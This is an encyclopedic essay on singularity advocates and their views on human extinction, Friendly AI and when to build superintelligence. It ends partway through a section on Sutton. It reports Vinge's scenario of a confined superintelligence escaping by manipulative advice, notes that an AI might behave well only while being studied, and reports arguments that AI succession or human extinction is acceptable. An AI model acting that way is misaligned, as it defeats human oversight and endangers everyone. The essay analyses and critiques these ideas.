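# Singularity advocates on human extinction, and whether a superintelligent AI can be made friendly

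## Singularity advocates and the terms of the dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds smarter than humans begin to drive technological change, beyond human prediction or control. Singularitarians, or singularity advocates, think the event is possible and desirable, and work to bring it about or to steer it. Many of them hope it will end disease, poverty and perhaps death. They disagree, often sharply, about whether it would also end the human species, and about how much that should count against it. Part of the dispute is over words, since "singularity", "friendly" and even "extinction" have each had several meanings.

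### Good's intelligence explosion

The worry predates the singularity movement. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) includes this remark in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Eight years after Turing, the British statistician I. J. Good described how machines might become so powerful. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) observed that a machine good enough at design could work on an even better machine, and that the result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the outcome depended on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

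Later writers cite the version published six years after that, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the phrase still refers to much the same thing, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up the next. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge keeps that proviso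 when he quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Most of the later argument descends from these two texts.

Good's reasoning requires designers to improve faster than the design problems get harder, which the passage does not establish and no definition of "ultraintelligent" can settle. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four years, and the machines reach whatever limits physics imposes within that time. If the problems instead get hard enough that each redesign takes a tenth longer than the last, even for the smarter designer, the machines still improve and overtake people, but without an intelligence explosion.

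Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He also named extermination as a possible result and made the machine's docility a condition of success. Later advocates have tended to keep only one or two of these three views.

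### Vinge's singularity

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, presented his essay at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen: a computer might "wake up", a large network might do the same, people might connect to computers so closely that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He argued by analogy that the change would be a sharp break. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those simulations much faster still would be to us roughly what we are to animals. Vinge called the event a singularity because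 existing models of the future would no longer be useful at that point.

He allowed that the singularity might never come. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, the hardware of 1993 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress would level off into a sort of golden age without runaway growth in intelligence. But he argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, and a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else achieves it first.

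Vinge was blunter than Good about safety. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He considered two proposals for controlling such a machine. The first, which the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had favored, was to confine the machine and use only its results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. The second proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly less able than machines without them, and that competition would then favor the dangerous machines.

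Neither reply is a proof. The story of the house assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, which anyone who hopes to shape the machine's aims would deny. The point about rules assumes a steep trade-off between safety and ability, which Vinge could not have measured in 1993.

He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI from scratch, but he ended up unsure. Millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, so enhanced people could form a sinister elite. An AI built from scratch might even be kinder than they would be.

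### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Vinge's essay contains several different fates for humanity, and a good deal of later argument goes astray by treating them as one.

Extinction in the plainest sense means that everyone is killed. Vinge called the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility". He added that governments with such powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens, adapting a remark Drexler had made about nanotechnology.

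Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, though they may still be alive and even comfortable. In the best future Vinge could picture, those who chose to remain unaltered would receive benign treatment, perhaps including the appearance, but not the reality, of being masters of godlike slaves. Someone who cares only that people live and flourish might accept this outcome, but someone who thinks humanity should govern itself would call it a catastrophe even if nobody had died.

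Succession means that descendants or machines take the place of human beings, which can go well or badly. Vinge's best hope was that humans "would become their own successors", gradually growing into something larger. His worst fear was also a form of succession, and he thought it might be scarier than extinction. In it, minds of roughly human ability would work as components inside greater ones. Some would do only signal processing, while others would be human-like but so devoted to their task that they would have been put in a mental hospital in his day. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to what we call human.

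These outcomes can overlap. An AI that killed everyone against their will would presumably have escaped control first, but an AI could also escape control without killing anyone. Succession might happen through mass killing, or without violence if people altered themselves or had fewer children until no biological humans remained. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct either way. A percentage forecast of "doom" therefore means little unless the forecaster says which of these outcomes it covers.

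### From believer to activist

Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991. He belonged to the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the biological limits of human life. Plus used the word to mean "one who believes the concept of a Singularity", according to a mailing-list reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI (*Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS*, 2001). By 2001 Yudkowsky had taken the word over. He later recalled, in a passage reproduced on the Alignment Forum, that Plus had not done much with it, and that he himself had asked for ownership and got it.

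In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end", so belief alone was no longer enough. He graded the commitment at 25 percent for helping when a chance turns up, 50 percent for looking for chances, and 80 percent for planning and creating them. The Singularity also had to be a natural event brought about by technology, not a religious Armageddon under another name.

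Yudkowsky's founding definition of the movement also included a requirement he called Globalism, under which Singularitarians must share whatever fate they expect for most of humanity. This excludes anyone who means to be the first person uploaded to a computer and leave everyone else behind. But the definition did not require a belief that humanity would survive, so someone who believes the singularity will exterminate humanity and go on to better things still qualifies if he expects it to exterminate him too. Yudkowsky thought at the time that humanity's best chance lay in reaching the singularity as fast as possible; much later, he called for general AI development to stop.

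In 2000 Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its original aim was to hasten the Singularity. Within about eight months, Yudkowsky began to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence, and the institute's work turned toward ensuring that it would. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

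The inventor Ray Kurzweil broadened the word "singularitarian" again. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he applies it to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life. Someone who dreads the Singularity could meet that definition. He also defines the Singularity differently, as a period of very fast change. He compares it to the function *y* = 1/*x*, which passes every finite limit as *x* approaches zero, though he grants that real growth would stay finite and only look vertical to people without enhancement. He estimates that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

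Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines until no distinction between the two remains. This is succession, but he insists the resulting world would still be human. Keeping the machine docile is much less urgent if people merge with it, which may be why he uses Good's famous paragraph as an epigraph but cuts it just before the proviso about docility, though MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* makes the same cut. Kurzweil concedes that the Singularity would amplify people's power to act on their destructive inclinations.

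Others have since applied the word "Singularitarian" to anyone who predicts a singularity. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps facetiously, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". The activist sense is more useful here, provided it includes people who work to steer the singularity as well as those who work to hasten it.

### Superintelligence, Friendly AI and alignment

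A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a similar idea. Vinge distinguished between weakly and strongly superhuman minds. A mind like ours running a million times faster would be only weakly superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, as a person's differs from a dog's. He suspected that a thousand years of living as a dog would not produce any human insight.

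Yudkowsky used the term "hard takeoff" for a singularity that unfolds over hours or weeks instead of months or decades. The exact duration matters less for safety than whether people could respond during it. In a hard takeoff they could not, so the AI's initial aims would have to be good enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for a superintelligence that reliably acts for the good of humans. His 2001 definition also required the AI to operate roughly within humanity's moral frame of reference, make decisions that benefit people and do not harm them, and have both the potential and the will to become at least as philosophically enlightened as a mind derived from humans. I. J. Good had asked for a docile machine, which would do what its owners told it and so be as good or bad as they were. A Friendly AI would have good aims of its own and might sometimes refuse its owners' orders.

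Researchers today mostly speak of alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend. The term overlaps with Friendly AI but is not equivalent to it. Alignment depends on whose intentions are meant, and an AI perfectly aligned with a tyrant would not be friendly to anyone else. Alignment also applies to today's modest systems, whereas Friendly AI was a standard for a machine that nobody had built.

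Those systems get their aims from training, rather than from a programmer who writes them down, as Good or Vinge probably imagined. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. They give it enormous quantities of text and have it assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. After each guess, an algorithm shifts the values slightly so that the actual next piece would have received a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text by dishonest or foolish people. During the next stage, reinforcement, the model produces answers or attempts tasks. Human raters, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs) score the results, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers choose the texts and the scores and then watch what the model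 does, but they never enter a goal that can later be read back out.

As of October 2026, systems made in this way write software, work through long technical tasks with little supervision and help with the research for their successors. Nobody has shown one that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. People disagree about whether the best of them already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks.

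### Four attitudes

Some advocates want to build superintelligence soon, because people are dying now of things it might cure and because delay could let worse builders develop it first. Others think that greater minds replacing humanity need not be a tragedy and might be an achievement. A third camp wants a superintelligence but would make it friendly first, because they think one built without that care would be hostile by default and would destroy humanity, out of indifference if not malice. Others, including some former members of these camps, now want to halt general AI development because they doubt that anyone can learn to make such a machine safe in time.

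## The case for building superintelligence soon

A superintelligence might cure diseases and aging, and it might also protect humanity from other technologies that could wipe it out. While the world waits for a safer machine, people continue to die and the other dangers remain.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky made an early version of this case in the *Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised in 2001 and later filed as obsolete. Under the heading "Solidarity", he argued that if humanity lasts another thousand years, somebody will eventually create a greater-than-human mind, whatever safeguards exist. Somebody could also create a superweapon. He most feared nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, which he expected to lead to a very short war across the whole planet. He thought people could only choose which of the two came first, and he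 preferred the superintelligence because, unlike a weapon, it "can have conscience".

The order matters because a superintelligence might remove the danger from the weapon, while the weapon would not make superintelligence safer. Suppose the weapon has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and the superintelligence a 20 percent chance. If the weapon comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent. If the superintelligence comes first and eliminates the weapon, the chance is 80 percent. Even if a delay made the superintelligence perfectly safe, humanity's chance would be only 70 percent, because it would still have to survive the weapon.

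The argument fails with other numbers. If superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone today and a delay would cut that to 10 percent, waiting gives a 63 percent chance of survival (0.7 × 0.9), against 50 percent for going first. So Yudkowsky's argument works only if superintelligence is already fairly safe or delay would do little to make it safer. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. By 2001 he still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to human beings. He also thought that dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age, an argument that does not depend on safety. The nanotechnological war has not happened, but someone worried about engineered pathogens could substitute them for it in the argument.

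Yudkowsky had two more objections to delay. The first was that it would mean certain death from old age for many people then alive. He mentioned that all four of his grandparents were living and that he wanted them to stay alive. The second was that any government strong enough to enforce a long delay would drive the key technologies into secret projects, probably those of rogue states or terrorists.

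He developed this last point under the heading "Nonsuppression". Although he expected nanotechnology to cause a war, he opposed banning or regulating it. He argued that a ban in the Western democracies would leave the technology to outlaws. It would also invite retaliation, since probably as many people love nanotechnology and dread AI as feel the reverse, and both sides lose if each tries to suppress the other's work. He thought fear would spread from one technology to the other, so a law against nanotechnology would make a law against AI more likely. He also did not trust anyone, including himself, to know which technologies humanity could do without. AI, for example, might need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply.

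Yudkowsky favored stopping the proliferation of dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons, and objected only to suppressing their development. That distinction is hard to maintain for a technology whose first successful use might decide humanity's future. The argument about outlaws also holds only if outlaws could build a superintelligence. That is more plausible for a clever program on an ordinary computer, as people imagined AI in 2000, than for a system that needs a vast data center.

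Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more general, economic argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They grant that faster technological development may raise the risk of a man-made catastrophe in any given year. But it also shortens the time that civilization spends at each dangerous level of technology, and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. Risk could therefore rise with wealth at first and then fall, and acceleration would bring the safe period forward. They conclude that acceleration usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, unless policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself adds to the danger. Their result assumes that every sector accelerates at once, so it does not cover speeding up AI alone while safety research keeps its old pace.

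### Kurzweil and defenses that grow with the dangers

Kurzweil has always been more relaxed than Yudkowsky. In *The Singularity Is Near* he concedes that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI could each do terrible damage, but he expects defenses to grow along with the threats. His favorite precedent is computer viruses, which became steadily more sophisticated as people responded with a kind of technological immune system that has kept the damage tolerable. He wanted governments to spend much more on similar defenses against engineered diseases, and eventually against self-replicating nanotechnology. He thought giving up these technologies altogether would require a totalitarian state and leave their development to people who ignored the ban.

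The precedent is weakest for AI, as Kurzweil more or less admitted. He wrote that no purely technical defense against a superintelligence could work, because a greater intelligence will find a way around whatever a lesser one devises. He hoped the machines would share human values because they would grow out of human society and become part of human bodies and brains, which is why merging with them matters so much to him.

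In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept to his old dates. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029, tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s, and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. He also expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when each year of research adds at least a year to the remaining life of someone who keeps up with the treatments. When a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, he said its criterion was too vague and warned that those who agreed to pause would fall behind those who did not. In June 2024 he told the *Guardian* that people should watch what AI does, but that simply opposing it was not sensible when the advantages were so great.

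Kurzweil expects machines to match people in 2029 and people to be able to merge with them some time in the 2030s. If he is right, very capable AI systems will exist for several years without being part of anyone, and they might improve a great deal in that time. During those years, his position offers little more protection than an ordinary appeal to good values and careful engineering.

### The break-even risk

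The most detailed argument for building superintelligence soon comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher better known for warning about it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make the danger a respectable academic subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical change everyone now alive will die within decades. To keep the question manageable, he adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist.

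He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that risk every year, and never a higher one, would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which beats never launching when

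(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence brought better medicine but did nothing about aging, so that the average person had 60 years left instead of 40, the same reasoning would give *x* < 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The general formula also allows for life getting better or worse. A person with a constant yearly risk of death *m* lives 1/*m* years on average. If each of those years has quality *q*, the whole is worth *q*/*m*. Write *m*₀ and *q*₀ for life before the launch and *m*₁ and *q*₁ for life after a successful one. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

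*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Doubling the quality of life raises the bound from 97.1 to 98.6 percent in the 1,400-year case and from 33 to 67 percent in the 60-year case.

The 97 percent is the level of risk at which launching and never launching give the same average lifespan, under assumptions that Bostrom later relaxes. He has told critics that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the simple model leaves out how the years are distributed and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fiftieth.

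The critics still have a point. In a footnote, Bostrom notes that *x* could also be the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. A project that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then do about as well on average lifespan as leaving everyone alone, yet most people would call it an atrocity. Bostrom has answered that actively killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even if the numbers match, and that the lottery would leave its survivors and victims very unequal. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on considerations that average lifespan leaves out, and anyone who accepts them has to allow that similar considerations might count against the launch.

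The model also includes only one kind of failure, death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of building one could be above 97 percent, and plausibly as high as 100 percent. That follows only if lifespan is all that matters, which leaves out loss of control and the chance that the AI would keep people alive in misery.

### How long to wait

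Bostrom's second model addresses the practical question of how long to delay superintelligence while safety research makes its launch less dangerous. Hardly anyone proposes a choice between building it immediately and never building it.

In a simplified version of the calculation, people face a 2.5 percent risk of death each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years. A launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts this chance by a tenth each year. The calculation ignores the value of the years people live before the launch. Waiting is clearly worth it at first, because one year lowers the risk from 50 to 45 percent. That raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent, while only 2.5 percent of people die. After about nine years, the risk is down to about 20 percent, and another year would lower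 it to 18. The best time to launch is then, because the chance of success would rise only from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent that the year's deaths would cancel.

The same reasoning gives a rule. If people die at a rate *m* and the danger shrinks at a rate *r*, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *r*), which in the example is 0.025/0.125. Bostrom's full model includes the years that people live before the launch and their small remaining risk of death after it. If *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, the best waiting time is

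*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in brackets is one or less. For the case above this comes to 9.4 years. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover many other cases, of which these are a selection:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
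| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety research goes very fast, because it soon finishes most of the job, and also when it goes very slowly, because waiting gains so little. Long waits are best only when research goes at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high. The result in the top row is the hardest to accept. If research achieved nothing and a launch had an 80 percent chance of killing everyone, launching at once would still maximize the life expectancy of people now alive.

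The best launch date depends on the model's assumption that everyone has the same chance of dying every year, set at 1 in 40 to give an average of 40 more years of life. In reality, most people die old. About 170,000 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each day, which is about 0.75 percent of the population a year, less than a third of the model's rate. At 0.75 percent, the best time to launch in the simplified example is nearly twenty years from now, when the risk is 7 percent. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best delay is somewhere between nine and twenty years. This doesn't overturn Bostrom's argument, but a delay of that length is not obviously "soon".

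Bostrom tests some of his other assumptions himself. Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. If each year counts 3 percent less than the one before, centuries of extra life are worth far less today, and the break-even risk for launching now or never falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety research that cuts it by 1 percent a year, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. He also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. If research cuts a 50 percent risk by a tenth each year and life is twice as good after the launch, the 3 percent discount and a moderate amount of this caution make the best wait 8.4 years. Launching then would still carry about a 21 percent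 chance of extinction.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worse-off should therefore favor an earlier launch.

The case for launching soon would be much weaker if people could live longer without superintelligence, because the surgery comparison depends on there being no other treatment. Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine alone would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people alive now could expect to live that long. Kurzweil's forecast of longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s would therefore be a reason to wait, if it rests on AI short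 of superintelligence. Bostrom treats such a breakthrough as a variation on his main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's earlier models assume that safety research advances at a steady pace. A further model divides the time before launch into two periods, one when nobody has AGI and one when somebody has it but has not yet deployed it at scale. In the first period, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess what the real one will be like. In the second, they can study the real one in confinement, probe it for failures and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" when the second period begins, followed by diminishing returns.

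In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for another year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, ending just as the fast progress does. If people could also speed up the development of AGI, the best choice in the model would be to do so immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

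On those figures, hurrying means launching at a risk of about 26 percent instead of about 20 percent, because it gives up five years of earlier safety research. In the model, this is worthwhile because existing people get the benefits five years sooner. The result depends heavily on the windfall, and the rates of 70 and 25 percent are Bostrom's assumptions, not measurements. The windfall might be much smaller if the system could detect when people were studying it and behave well only then.

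Somebody also has to be able to pause. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, since this needs no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leaders are only a few months ahead of their rivals, while the best pause in his models is often more than a year. A pause longer than that lead would require competitors or governments to cooperate, and he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to check compliance. Without such cooperation, developers who had moved quickly toward superintelligence would have no time left to slow down before fully deploying it.

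Bostrom has many worries about pauses in general, several of which repeat the old principle of Nonsuppression. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programs. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that pushes the future toward totalitarianism. If hardware kept improving during a pause, AI ability might leap suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban. He grants that pushing for a pause could have good side effects, such as more money for safety research, and says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

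Some readers missed the disclaimer. Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous leader of the effective accelerationism movement, praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration and said that slowing down was the greatest existential risk, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026). That claim is much stronger than anything in the models, which favor some delay in most cases where the danger is large.

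### People who do not exist yet

If everyone dies, there will be no later generations. On the person-affecting view, this makes extinction no worse than the deaths alone, and most objections to Bostrom's paper start with that claim.

Many of Bostrom's critics learned this way of thinking from him. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considered how many people could eventually live if humanity spread to other stars. For a utilitarian who counts all of them equally, every second of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than one percent of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This differs so much from the best wait of 9.4 years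 because the two calculations count different people's interests.

A person can favor a longer wait without going as far as "Astronomical Waste" does. If a 50 percent risk of extinction falls by a tenth each year, launching after 9.4 years gives the average living person about 910 more years of life, with a 19 percent risk of extinction. Launching after 20 years gives about 813 more years, with a 6 percent risk. Existing people would lose roughly a tenth of their life expectancy, nearly all of it in centuries they have no firm claim to, and the risk of extinction would fall by two thirds. Anyone who places even a modest value on the existence of later generations should probably accept that trade.

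Bostrom says he left the impersonal view for later work, and warns that this work might never get done. He has also told critics that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one component of a more complicated view, and that it helps to work out what each component implies before combining them. He adds that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but a government could care less about future people than about its present citizens and still care whether any future people exist.

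The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this defense infuriating. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom reach conclusions in favor of speed and then, if anybody objects, say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for which half of the analysis he chose to publish first, particularly if a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the other half. Philosophers often explore views without endorsing them, but Häggström worries about what policymakers and the heads of AI companies will do with the motto about harbors and berths, which is likely to be repeated more widely than the qualifications.

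### Consent

Häggström also objects that the models measure people's well-being and largely ignore what people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, or a 20 percent chance, or even 1 percent, for the prospect of living to 1,000. An advocate of speed could reply that such people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this reply paternalism and thinks it is a poor excuse for exposing everyone to a large risk of death.

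Bostrom does discuss one kind of preference, people's concern for others. Old people who would benefit from an early launch may want a later one for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He considers only relatives and friends who are already alive. Existing people can also want great-grandchildren to be born, or human life to continue at all, and those wishes favor only a later launch.

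The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient hears the risks and decides for himself whether to have the operation, and another patient with the same disease can refuse. Launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once. Häggström does not ask for the consent of every person on Earth, which he admits would amount to a complete prohibition. He thinks it is reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before the most momentous action in history, and he is shocked that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. An advocate of speed might answer that nobody consented to aging either, and that a ban imposed by a healthy majority would also decide the matter for dying people who would gladly take the risk. Either decision would impose a risk of death on people who would have chosen differently.

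## The view that humanity may rightly be replaced

Singularity advocates who favor speed consider human extinction the worst possible result of their project. Others think extinction would be tolerable, and perhaps even good, if better minds followed.

### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave this view its best-known image in *Mind Children* (1988), where he expected a "postbiological" future with the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued that genes once carried almost everything organisms passed on, but that humans also pass on knowledge through brains, libraries and computers. This culture still depends on biological people to maintain it. Moravec wrote that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture can then pass from one generation of machines to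 the next.

Moravec thought biology preserves the cultural half of a person poorly. Genes usually survive in children and relatives, but much of what a person has learned dies with them. In his view, machines that carried on human culture would be our cultural heirs.

In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) called the thought of being upstaged by our artificial progeny "disappointing" and described a way to join them. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that reproduces its signals. The patient presses a button that substitutes the program for the real tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. By the end the skull is empty, the mind runs on a computer, and the abandoned body dies.

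Moravec dismissed the alternative, a genetically engineered superhuman, as a "second-rate kind of robot" that only "human chauvinists" would consider superior. His objection was mostly about engineering, since protein tolerates little heat or radiation. But the term "human chauvinists" also suggests that favoring our own species is a prejudice, and the moral case for succession starts from that idea.

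### The Shiva-Singularity

Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* considered a scenario in which people were certain that every superintelligence would kill us all. Yudkowsky thought the whole species might still unite behind this "Shiva-Singularity", presumably named for the Hindu god of destruction. He thought dying while bringing a better mind into the world was "significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar". He found this much less attractive than the outcome he hoped for, endless growth for every human, but he thought the best available choice might not be a good one.

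The comparison with old age is weak. People who die of old age usually leave behind children, friends and unfinished work for others to continue, and many find meaning in that. A Shiva-Singularity would take those away too.

Yudkowsky also suggested that superintelligences that broke us up for spare atoms might be right to do so. He wrote that if someone enhanced us until we understood the issues, we would by hypothesis agree with the superintelligences and commit suicide. He based this on his respect for intelligence. He had noticed that every earlier mind, including his own past selves, had missed arguments that later seemed decisive. But by saying "by hypothesis", he assumed what he needed to show. A superintelligence might kill people because it had discovered a moral truth or because it wanted their atoms, and its victims could not tell which.

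Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism applied directly to this case, since anyone who welcomed extermination had to expect it for himself. He compared the rule to the definition of a libertarian, who must favor liberty for everyone, not just himself. He made it part of the definition of a Singularitarian because he feared that people might otherwise hijack the idea, and critics would then correctly call Singularitarians Nazis.

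Globalism rules out killing other people for one's own advantage, but it does not give anyone the right to decide for them, just as a captain willing to drown may not sink a ship full of passengers. Yudkowsky himself said that the principle was a matter of definition and had nothing to do with morality.

### Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, who led an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, thought people would eventually fight over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects". *The Artilect War*, a paper that condenses his 2005 book of the same name, describes three groups. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, "Terrans" want to prevent it, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains.

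The Cosmists mainly argue that human concerns look pathetic in a universe billions of years old, where people live only "a puny 80 years". Artilects, they say, could explore and understand that universe, and building them would also give non-religious people something to revere. In the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis describes the goal as "the next rung up the ladder of dominant species".

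The Terrans answer that artilects might see people as pests and wipe them out. They call the Cosmists "supremely selfish" for gambling with the lives of people who want no part in the project. De Garis expects Terrans to conclude that killing a few million Cosmists is better than losing billions of people, and he predicts a war late this century with billions of dead. He gets that death toll by extending a curve of war deaths through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is a weak basis for a forecast.

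De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might exterminate us. The votes split about evenly, ranging from 60/40 in favor to 60/40 against. People who attend such talks aren't representative of humanity, but the result suggests that the Cosmist view appeals to more than a few eccentrics. De Garis described himself as highly ambivalent about the question.

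### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, is the most prominent recent defender of succession. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023, and in September 2025 he set out his argument for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world.
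2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable.

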